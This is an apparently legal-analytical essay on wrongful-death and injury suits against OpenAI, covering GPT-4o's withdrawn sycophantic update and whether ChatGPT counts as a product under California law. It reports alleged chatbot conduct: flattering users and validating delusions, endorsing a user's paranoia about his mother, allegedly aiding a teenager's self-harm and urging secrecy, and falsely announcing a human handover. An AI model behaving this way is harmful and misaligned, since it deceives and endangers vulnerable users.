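OpenAI itself has described one failure of this kind. It released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, according to the text reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). That feedback included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

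OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It linked this behaviour to mental health and emotional over-reliance, the harms the plaintiffs allege.

OpenAI also gave a more exact cause, which was that the update had added a reward signal built from the thumbs data. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the formula above, this changed what went into the score, and agreeable answers scored higher. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted another passage, in which OpenAI said that changes to memory, feedback and fresh data had each looked beneficial alone but may have increased sycophancy when combined.

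OpenAI staff informally test new models before launch in what they call "vibe checks", and some of the company's expert testers had doubts about the overly agreeable version of ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later said this was "the wrong call", according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes the problem to lapses in quality control during alignment, the stage of training meant to make a model behave as its developers want.

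For the plaintiffs, the episode shows that by early May 2025 OpenAI knew that user feedback could make the model sycophantic, thought this could affect mental health, and was able to reverse a bad update within days. But the dates are a problem for them, because Adam Raine died two weeks before the update came out and Irwin's heaviest use came about three weeks after OpenAI started to remove it. Both complaints also quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as though it described the model in general, but OpenAI was describing the withdrawn update.

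The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the ordinary GPT-4o was also too agreeable. OpenAI's statement that a signal had been "holding sycophancy in check" helps them a little, because it implies that the model already had some tendency toward sycophancy.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known study of how sycophancy affects users is independent of the lawsuits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more than the humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

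The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval would be using ratings like these.

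These results support part of the plaintiffs' theory, namely that agreeable answers can strengthen a belief and that people come back for more of them. But the experiments were short, the participants discussed quarrels, and none of them developed a delusion. Researchers cannot ethically use experiments like these to test whether months of agreement can start a psychosis or only worsen one that has already begun.

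### Adam Raine and the rules on self-harm

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for homework. By late autumn he was telling it about anxiety, emotional numbness and thoughts of suicide. His parents allege that from January 2025 it discussed methods with him, and that it recognized injuries in photographs he uploaded but continued the conversation. They allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it urged him to keep his family from seeing the signs, and that it also offered to draft a farewell note. His daily use grew from under an hour in December to nearly four hours in March. He died on 11 April 2025.

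The Raines blame OpenAI's written rules as well as its training. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse certain kinds of content, including self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. It instructed the model to give users in distress room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and supply crisis resources, but also said that the model "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put them under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines say these changes replaced a clear refusal with engagement.

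The documents the plaintiffs quote are less one-sided than the plaintiffs suggest. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", and a teenager who says he feels hopeless is not obviously asking for any of those. The later rules still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Elsewhere in their complaint, the Raines say that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, and that the problem was a conflicting instruction to "assume best intentions". There is also a humane argument for not ending a conversation with a suicidal person, who may take the ending as another rejection.

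The stronger part of the Raines' case is that the rules were supposed to make ChatGPT sympathize but firmly refuse to help with self-harm, and it allegedly gave Adam both sympathy and help. If the transcripts confirm this, the plaintiffs don't have to show that the 2022 guidelines were perfect.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post on its safeguards, saying its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse" (quoted in Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). It also conceded that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI has since contested the suit, arguing in part that Adam broke its terms of use.

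### Jacob Irwin and the faster-than-light drive

Irwin, who survived, was 30 and worked in cybersecurity. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, sending 10 to 20 messages a day about his job. In the spring of 2025 he began discussing physics with it and came to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. His lawyers quote ChatGPT calling his theory "one of the most robust" ever proposed and telling him that historical figures would study him. When he mentioned that talking with his mother had made him feel grounded, it replied that she had looked at him as if he were still 12.

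At the end of May, his mother took him to an emergency room. He had no earlier psychiatric history, according to the complaint, and in June a doctor diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". The diagnosis is unusual and valuable evidence because it comes from a doctor who examined him at the time, not an expert hired for the lawsuit. He lost his home and, by the complaint's count, spent 63 days in hospital, although the stays it gives dates for add up to fewer than 60.

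Two of the complaint's other exhibits are weaker. The lawyers say that ChatGPT validated Irwin's delusions at least 1,298 times, but that figure depends on what they counted as validation. They also attach a "self-assessment" that his mother obtained by asking ChatGPT what had gone wrong. The answer listed failures such as missing signs of distress and encouraging too much use. But a chatbot that tends to agree with people would probably agree with a mother who asks how it harmed her son, so the answer is poor evidence of how ChatGPT works.

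A sycophancy claim fits Irwin's case better than Adam Raine's. The chatbot's alleged fault was almost entirely that it agreed with Irwin, and a physics student could have refuted the belief it agreed with.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother

First County Bank's suit concerns Suzanne Adams, who never used ChatGPT. Her son, Soelberg, was a 56-year-old former technology worker who lived with her and later killed her. The bank says that he was already mentally unstable when he started using GPT-4o, and that the chatbot then developed his suspicions into a complete picture of the world.

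Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) gives examples from the complaint. When a blinking printer in his mother's office disturbed Soelberg, ChatGPT allegedly told him that the printer was a surveillance device and that she knew. When he said that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, it treated this as part of an assassination plot. It told him that he had survived more than ten attempts on his life and that it loved him. The bank alleges that OpenAI had stopped requiring the model to reject false premises.

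*OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that Soelberg posted hours of video of his chats online, but that the public chats don't show him discussing killing his mother or himself. The bank says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history. The public record therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT endorsed his delusions about his mother, but not the claim that it discussed violence with him.

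OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it would review the filings, but it did not address the merits of the claims. It also said it was improving ChatGPT's training to recognize distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support.

A warning on the screen might have helped Adam Raine's parents or Irwin, but Adams was not the user and would never have seen it. Only a change in what ChatGPT wrote to her son, or an intervention by someone at OpenAI, could have protected her.

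### Stopping a conversation or calling for help

The plaintiffs say ChatGPT made no such intervention. They argue that OpenAI already had the means, because ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and blocks images that break its content policy. These examples show that OpenAI can train a model to refuse. The comparison is more persuasive for suicide, which users often mention outright, than for delusion. A request for the text of a named book is easy to recognize, but a man describing a new theory of physics might be ill, joking or writing a novel. Ending a conversation or alerting someone outside it is also a bigger step than refusing one request.

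The Raines say OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations and spotted growing isolation and planning. But they also report that OpenAI's moderation software, a separate program for detecting harmful content, gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm score of 0%. In that instance, the fault would be a detector that missed the danger rather than a decision to ignore a warning. A group of clinicians proposed a simpler safeguard in September 2025. Whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, they said, ChatGPT should immediately state that it is not human and cannot provide the support needed, and direct the user to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

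The most concrete allegation about escalation comes from the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in mid-2025 after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a summary of their suit by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports their claim that the chatbot displayed a message about handing him over to a human, but that no human came and ChatGPT continued the conversation. A jury could follow that claim without a theory of sycophancy, because the message was either true or false, and OpenAI's records should show whether any such handover existed.

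### A week of safety testing

The plaintiffs trace many of these failures to the spring of 2024. They allege that when Altman learned Google would present a new version of Gemini on 14 May, he moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The Raines quote an employee who said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Much of this comes from press reports, so the plaintiffs will need discovery to obtain evidence for it.

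The plaintiffs will also have to connect the missing weeks of testing to the injuries. OpenAI's preparedness team, which called its testing "squeezed," assesses catastrophic risks, so more time might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would respond to a lonely teenager or a man with a theory of time travel.

The Raines have a better argument about the kind of test OpenAI ran. They rely on a technical document that the company published with its successor model, GPT-5, in August 2025. They say it suggests that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, asking one harmful question and recording one answer. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on conversations of several turns. The second set of questions may have been harder in other ways too, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop. Even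 so, people use ChatGPT in conversations, and OpenAI promoted GPT-4o for its conversational manner. If OpenAI tested only single answers, it did not examine the riskiest use, which is long conversations, and more weeks of the same testing would not have changed that.

### How far newer models have changed

OpenAI designed parts of GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), it reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts written to provoke them. That is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but a heavy user would still get many flattering answers. Collins and colleagues report that some users complained that OpenAI had removed too much of ChatGPT's personality, and Altman promised to bring some of it back. In October 2025 he announced a version that would behave "more like what people liked about 4o". OpenAI therefore still had the incentive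 that the mechanism predicts, even after it had recognized the problem.

GPT-5 is well over a year old, and its scores are weak evidence about later models. The suit over Mathias Habib, the Lebanese teenager who died in April 2026, tests whether the plaintiffs' theory applies to models other than GPT-4o. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. Tech Justice Law says he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

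Focal News's summary of the complaint says the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT allegedly took on the role of a philosophy mentor and brought up dark ideas about existence unprompted. Mathias's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that the chats led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. In late March Mathias began to write about suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

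If that account is right, the safeguards OpenAI added after the first lawsuits did not work for him. Mathias's family says that ChatGPT supplied the ideas itself, which is not sycophancy in the usual sense, whereas Irwin supplied his own theory and ChatGPT praised it. Training on approval better explains why a chatbot would agree with a bleak thought than why it would raise one, so Mathias's lawyers may need evidence of a different flaw from the one central to the earlier cases.

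## Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service

The allegations about flattery, memory and hurried testing can support a strict liability claim only if ChatGPT is a product. In California, the judge decides that as a question of law, so Judge Schulman could rule on it at the demurrer stage, before a jury hears the claims involving Adam Raine or Jacob Irwin.

Judges created strict liability to solve problems with factory goods. An injured buyer often had a contract with the shop but not with the factory, and courts frequently refused to let the buyer sue the factory without one, a barrier lawyers call lack of privity. Buyers who got past that obstacle still had to prove carelessness inside a factory they had never seen. Strict liability removed both obstacles. Someone who consults a doctor or hires a gardener deals directly with the person doing the work, who adapts it to the customer, so judges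 saw less need for a special rule and left services under negligence law.

### Charts, mushrooms and electricity

Many courts start from section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, are products when their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible goods. Services are not products, even when a business sells them. Judge Carolyn Kuhl quoted this definition in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), a ruling on claims that Instagram, TikTok and other platforms had addicted children.

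ChatGPT is intangible, so the plaintiffs have to show that it is analogous to a tangible product. California's Court of Appeal accepted such an analogy in *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1985), when it let a woman who was severely shocked at home by a 7,000-volt surge argue that the electricity itself was a defective product. The court reasoned that strict liability would spare her from proving negligence, encourage safety and spread the cost among the utility's customers. The same reasons would apply to ChatGPT, but Kuhl objected that they would also apply to almost any injury, so accepting them as sufficient would turn virtually every civil wrong into a product claim.

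A harder problem for the plaintiffs is that ChatGPT supplies words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a reference book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, to pick wild mushrooms, and needed liver transplants after eating them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the physical book might be a product but the ideas in it were not. The judges feared that people would hesitate to share ideas if a mistake could make them liable without fault.

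The same court accepted that aviation charts were different. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), a chart left out the highest ground near an airport, and the California Court of Appeal treated the chart as a product. The judges in *Winter* compared such a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might belong with the charts. The social media plaintiffs relied on that remark, but Kuhl gave it no weight because *Winter* did not involve software.

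*Fluor* may matter more than *Winter* in San Francisco because Schulman can disagree with a federal court about California law but must follow a published decision of the state's Court of Appeal unless another one conflicts with it. The court in *Fluor* stressed that the chart was dangerous because it departed from its "own design standards". The ChatGPT plaintiffs can make a similar argument because the model allegedly enabled self-harm, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. The comparison is imperfect because every pilot who bought the chart got the same error, while ChatGPT conversations differ from user to user. The Restatement also criticizes the chart cases and would treat a false chart as a misrepresentation.

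The closest California appellate decision on software is *Hardin v. PDX* (2014). A patient went blind after taking a drug, and the pharmacy's information sheet had omitted the manufacturer's most serious warning. She blamed the software that allowed the pharmacy to shorten the sheet. The software company replied that information is not a product. She answered that the program was defective, not the information it produced, which is very close to what the ChatGPT plaintiffs need to argue. The court let her claim continue, saying only that the company might be right but had not yet shown it.

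### The case for a service

OpenAI has some basis for calling ChatGPT a "software-based service", a phrase the National Law Review quotes from the company's filings. The app on a user's phone sends each message to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and return an answer. OpenAI can change the model overnight, as it did in April 2025. Users also have accounts and agreements with OpenAI, so lack of privity does not stop them from suing.

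When a customer receives both a thing and a service, California courts ask which the customer mainly wanted. In *Sharufa v. Festival Fun Parks* (2020), a man broke his hip and pelvis on a water slide. The Court of Appeal held that he had paid for the park's entertainment, not for the slide, so he could not sue the park in strict liability. OpenAI could argue that people come to ChatGPT for help, as they would go to a tutor, and care little about the software that provides it.

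Some of the plaintiffs' own allegations support the view that ChatGPT is a service. McGuireWoods (2025), summarizing the suit over Zane Shamblin's death, reports the claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act as an "unlicensed confidant/therapist". Therapists provide a service, and a patient harmed by a therapist normally sues for negligence. Emphasizing that ChatGPT took a therapist's place therefore makes it sound more like a service.

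### The case for a product

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI mass-produces ChatGPT. In their petition to the Superior Court of California, they said that the first eight cases involved the same product "(and even version)", and that OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Everyone using a given version of GPT-4o used the same set of trained numbers. A stored note about Irwin's physics changed the text the model received, but not the model itself. In that respect ChatGPT is more like a lathe than a tutor, because OpenAI designed it once and supplied it to millions of strangers.

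What the parties call ChatGPT will not decide whether it is a product or a service. Meetali Jain, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, has called it "a product designed by people", according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, and the law firm Anderson Kill notes that the Raines also present it as a consumer product. The social media plaintiffs pointed out that the platforms' owners had themselves called the platforms products, but this did not persuade Kuhl, because the test depends on how earlier cases defined a product and on the reasons for strict liability. By the same logic, OpenAI cannot win by calling ChatGPT a service.

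Those reasons apply most strongly to the estate of Suzanne Adams, who never used ChatGPT, had no agreement with OpenAI, and had no opportunity to judge the chatbot for herself. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders, partly because they cannot inspect a product or choose a safer one. OpenAI therefore cannot rebut her estate's claim by pointing to its direct relationship with its users.

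### The ruling in Garcia

The best-known ruling on a chatbot favours the plaintiffs. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that Character.AI "misrepresents itself as a real person" and even a lover, and that his mental health soon declined severely. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that, according to the complaint, he took his life moments after telling a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character that he would "come home right now".

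Character.AI asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the strict liability claims. It argued in part that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. Conway refused on 21 May 2025, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Sewell was harmed through conversations, but Conway reasoned that these "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which included a failure to check users' ages.

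Ganesh summarizes the ruling as finding that the chatbot is a product, but leaves out the limit Conway set. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, read the ruling more narrowly, as one about design defects.

Conway's reasoning also has a gap. A printing press makes a dangerous mushroom book possible, but the court in *Winter* did not treat the advice as a defect in the book. Her distinction works best for features that could have prevented a conversation regardless of its content, such as an age check or a time limit. Sycophancy is harder to separate from ideas and expressions because it appears only in the words the model writes. The plaintiffs can reply that sycophancy is a pattern across many answers on many subjects, and that OpenAI has measured and reduced it as an engineering problem. A judge could accept that argument without making OpenAI liable for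 any particular opinion ChatGPT expressed.

A California judge may find the ruling persuasive but does not have to follow it. Conway applied Florida law. In July 2025 she declined to certify the ruling for immediate appeal, and the parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

### Judge Kuhl's reasons for refusing

Kuhl had reached a different result in October 2023, under California law and in a coordinated proceeding much like Schulman's. The companies demurred to the master complaint that children and parents had filed in the *Social Media Cases*, and she dismissed all the product liability claims at issue.

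Kuhl first considered whether the platforms were comparable to tangible goods. The plaintiffs said each platform ran on common software, and she accepted that as true. But they also said the software studied each child and adapted to keep that child watching. Kuhl concluded that users, like customers of a service, dealt directly with a company that adjusted what it gave them, rather than all experiencing one uniform product.

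Kuhl also thought that the usual tests for a defective design would not work. A jury applying them has to know what an ordinary consumer expects from the product or what benefits its design provides. Everybody knows what a lawn mower is for, but people use a social media site for different purposes. A grandmother may use it only to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business uses it to find customers and a teenager wants comments on her photographs. Kuhl wrote that without a "static product" there was no reasonable basis for the tests.

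Kuhl's remaining reason was that the plaintiffs accused the companies of deliberately building features to hold children's attention, knowing that this could hurt them. In her view, using product liability for such a case would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She thought strict liability was meant for dangers that consumers could not anticipate and makers might not have noticed, and that a case about deliberate choices therefore belonged under negligence.

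Much of this applies to ChatGPT at least as well as to Instagram. ChatGPT writes a new answer to every message, and people use it for homework, computer code, recipes and help with grief. But a product can have several purposes. The Shopsmith in Greenman combined three tools, and a person using any of them would have expected it to hold the wood securely. Similarly, ChatGPT's users may want different things from it and still all expect it not to encourage a suicide.

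How far Kuhl's point about deliberate conduct applies depends on the motives the plaintiffs attribute to OpenAI. If OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users so they would keep talking, the case closely resembles the one she treated as negligence. If the flattery was an unwanted result of training on users' approval, which is the better-supported explanation, the flattery looks more like the unnoticed fault in a lathe. The complaints mostly allege deliberate design, which may weaken the argument that ChatGPT is a product.

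The ChatGPT plaintiffs can also argue that ChatGPT gave false information, as long as Section 230 does not protect its answers. Kuhl distinguished the aviation chart in *Fluor* partly because its information was wrong. The social media plaintiffs could not say the same about Instagram posts without inviting a Section 230 defence, since other people had written them. But OpenAI's own model allegedly told Irwin that his theory was among the most robust ever proposed, and his lawyers can call that answer false.

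Schulman does not have to follow Kuhl, because a written trial court ruling "has no precedential value", a rule the San Diego Superior Court quoted in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023). But another California trial judge had taken the same view as Kuhl in March 2023, finding in *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* that Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product".

### Taking the features one at a time

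A month after Kuhl's ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered similar claims in the federal social media litigation, also in California. She asked whether each challenged feature resembled a tangible thing, and declined to classify a whole platform as a product or a service. She compared parental controls to the locks on medicine bottles and televisions, and tools for limiting time online to timers and alarms. She therefore allowed product claims about such features to go ahead.

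Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes *Garcia* as extending this approach from social media to a standalone AI system. In an April 2026 article, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green predicted that courts would continue with "granular, feature-level analyses" and that no single answer would emerge for AI as a whole. Under this approach, a judge doesn't have to classify all of ChatGPT as either a product or a service, which would be awkward because it has characteristics of both.

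Schulman could divide the plaintiffs' list of alleged defects by whether each feature has a physical counterpart. The missing safeguards clearly do, since an age check is like a lock and an automatic stop is like a cut-off switch. ChatGPT's memory is less certain, though a judge might compare it to a filing cabinet. The human-like manner and the sycophancy have no clear counterpart, and OpenAI would call them expression. The plaintiffs might then keep their product claims about missing safeguards but lose those about flattery, which Ganesh treats as central.

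Dividing the claims this way would also make them harder to explain to a jury, because the plaintiffs say the features caused harm in combination. If jurors could consider ChatGPT's memory of Irwin but not its praise for his physics, they would be judging only part of what allegedly happened to him.

### Chatbot cases in 2026

Lawyers were still relying heavily on *Garcia* well into 2026. The next important decision could also come from Florida, as *Garcia* did. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court there to dismiss a suit over the shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. These arguments mainly concern negligence, so the judge may be able to decide much of the case without deciding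 whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

Some plaintiffs would prefer ChatGPT to be classed as a service. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance sued OpenAI in Illinois over a person who had used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. The insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, and notes in its complaint that ChatGPT scored 297 on the bar examination but that no state has admitted it to practise. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green treat the case as an example of service liability, in which a court may ask whether the provider met the standards of a profession. If the court in San Francisco ruled that ChatGPT is not a product, the families suing there could use the same argument and ask what a competent counsellor would have done when Adam Raine mentioned suicide.

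### What a finding of "service" would cost the plaintiffs

A finding that ChatGPT is a service would defeat the strict liability claims but not the lawsuits as a whole, so Ganesh's statement in the National Law Review that it would be dispositive is only partly right. Kuhl rejected product status but, in the same ruling, allowed a negligence claim against every platform and a fraudulent concealment claim against Meta.

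She based the negligence claim on a section of California's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The rule applies to managing property, and she reasoned that the companies were managing their platforms. She relied on *Hacala v. Bird Rides* (2023), in which a pedestrian tripped over a rented electric scooter. The rental company could locate its scooters through an app but had allegedly left badly parked ones where they were. The Court of Appeal held that the company owed pedestrians a duty of care. The injured visitor in *Sharufa* could also continue his negligence claim after losing the argument about the slide.

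Kuhl removed the product claims from the March 2026 social media case before the verdict. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the verdict against Meta and YouTube as one of negligence and argues that California should now recognize platform features as products. Epstein Becker Green's lawyers, however, say that the jury applied "product liability logic" to an algorithm.

However, plaintiffs have to plead the right kind of negligence. Kuhl dismissed four claims as product claims, including two labelled negligence, one for the platforms' design and one for failure to warn. Kuhl let the general negligence claim proceed. Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family's original complaint, includes two strict liability claims and two negligence claims, labelled "negligence (design defect)" and "negligence (failure to warn)". If Schulman followed Kuhl closely, all four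 could fail, although judges usually let plaintiffs rewrite a claim pleaded in the wrong form. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in April 2026 by Edelson PC, which also represents the Raines, puts negligent entrustment and general negligence ahead of strict liability.

Other legal claims do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Shamblin's parents accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main accusation in the eight state attorneys general's suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, which a company can do about a service as easily as about a product.

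The plaintiffs would still lose several advantages if ChatGPT were a service:

- Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff in a strict liability case can show that a product's design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove that the maker was careless.
- Strict liability can reach companies that distributed a product as well as the one that made it. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied it to Amazon over a defective product sold on its site. Without it, the plaintiffs would have to show that Microsoft was itself at fault.
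- *Greenman* does not let a manufacturer set the limits of its own responsibility for a defective product by contract. California courts sometimes enforce agreements that limit liability for ordinary negligence, so OpenAI's terms of use could become more important.

Most of the plaintiffs would lose less than this list suggests, because much of their best evidence concerns OpenAI's conduct. The hurried safety testing, the changed rules on self-harm and the withdrawn update all bear directly on whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

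The negligence claims are also vulnerable, because the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed the injured person a duty of care. The mushroom hunters in *Winter* lost on negligence too, because the court held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. OpenAI is in a weaker position than that publisher, since it trained the model that wrote the words. But duty could be a serious obstacle for Adams's estate and others suing over injuries to people who never used ChatGPT, as OpenAI's defence in the Florida shooting case suggests. Those plaintiffs therefore have the most to lose if ChatGPT is not a product.

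A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would weaken Ganesh's prediction more than it would weaken most of the lawsuits. The families could still win large sums for negligence, but those wins would not change products liability law. An appellate decision that chatbots are services would change it, however, by establishing that it does not cover them.

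## How a language model's design could be judged defective

If Judge Schulman lets any of the product claims go ahead, the plaintiffs will still have to show that ChatGPT has a design defect. California courts use two tests for this, which the state's Supreme Court set out in a case about a construction machine.

In August 1970, Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, which resembles a large forklift, at a building site in Santa Cruz. While he was lifting lumber on sloping ground, his co-workers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber injured him badly. His experts said the loader needed seat belts, a roll bar and outriggers, which are arms that brace a machine against the ground. The maker's experts blamed Barker's inexperience and said seat belts would have made it harder to escape in an emergency.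 Barker lost at trial but won an appeal over the judge's instructions to the jury. Justice Tobriner, in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), held that a design is defective if it fails either of two tests:

- Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in another foreseeable way.
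- Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury. The maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### What users expect of a chatbot

The consumer-expectations test simplifies a trial. In a 1982 case about a passenger thrown from her seat on a turning bus, photographs showing that she had no bar to grab were enough to take the claim to a jury. When this test applies, the maker cannot defend the design with expert evidence about its risks and benefits, as Justice Baxter explained in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). If the test applied to ChatGPT, the families suing OpenAI could avoid a long argument about error rates.

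But *Soule* also limits the consumer-expectations test to cases in which users know from everyday experience that the product fell below a minimum level of safety. One of the court's examples was a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. Terri Soule claimed that a badly designed frame and wheel bracket had let a wheel of her Camaro collapse in a collision and crush the floor into her ankles. The court held that drivers don't know how such parts should behave in a particular crash, so her jury should have considered only the design's risks and benefits.

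The consumer expectations test fits Adam Raine's case best. Jurors don't need to understand language models to expect that a chatbot will not help a 16-year-old hide suicidal plans from his parents. Jacob Irwin's case is harder because users probably have no shared view of how soon or how firmly a chatbot should challenge an amateur theory of physics.

*Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) makes even the Raines' position less secure. Mallory Harcourt had owned a Tesla Model X for four days when she left its key fob inside and a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and drove it into her. The car had no start button, and she argued that nobody expects a toddler to be able to drive a car. The California Court of Appeal accepted that this might be true but held that it was not enough. Most injuries surprise the person who suffers them, so a test based on surprise would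 make nearly every product defective. The judges stressed that the misuse was unusual and that the Model X was not a normal car.

OpenAI can make much the same argument, because ChatGPT is a new kind of software and the teenager allegedly broke its terms of use. But the comparison has limits, because people routinely talk to ChatGPT about suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to more than a million people a week.

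Harcourt had given up the risk-benefit test before trial, so she lost her whole case when the consumer expectations test did not apply, although the trial judge had said she "may be right" about the car being defective. The ChatGPT plaintiffs would therefore be foolish to rely on consumer expectations alone.

### Risks, benefits and the burden of proof

Under the risk-benefit test, jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. Tobriner put the burden of proof on the maker, so the maker loses if jurors find the evidence evenly balanced. He did this because most of the evidence concerns technical matters that the maker knows best.

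The law therefore does not require the plaintiffs to prove that OpenAI could have built a safer ChatGPT. They will still want to prove it, because a jury with no safer design to compare with GPT-4o may conclude that its dangers were unavoidable.

The jury may use hindsight. Evidence that users have learned to expect flattery would not help OpenAI. In 1972 the same court held that a lawn mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though anybody could see the hole.

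The two sides are likely to disagree about which benefits count. OpenAI will want jurors to consider the benefits of everything people do with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs can reply that the test concerns the benefits of the challenged design, so jurors should count only what users gained from the flattery or the lack of an automatic stop. That benefit is much smaller, although warmth and continuity do matter to lonely people.

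OpenAI may also point to safeguards that the model had. Justice Richardson agreed in *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978) that a carmaker may offer evidence of other safety features that compensate for an alleged flaw. OpenAI says that ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. That helps its case, but advice to call a crisis line compensates for little if the same conversation contained the help with self-harm that his parents allege.

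### Missing warnings and careless design

The failure-to-warn claims depend on whether OpenAI knew or could have known of the risk. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), a case about asbestos, the California Supreme Court let the maker offer evidence of what scientists knew at the time. Without that defence, the court said, a maker would become the "virtual insurer of its product's safe use". Justice Mosk later applied the rule to prescription drugs in *Carlin v. Superior Court*, where he described the dangers it covers as known or "reasonably scientifically knowable".

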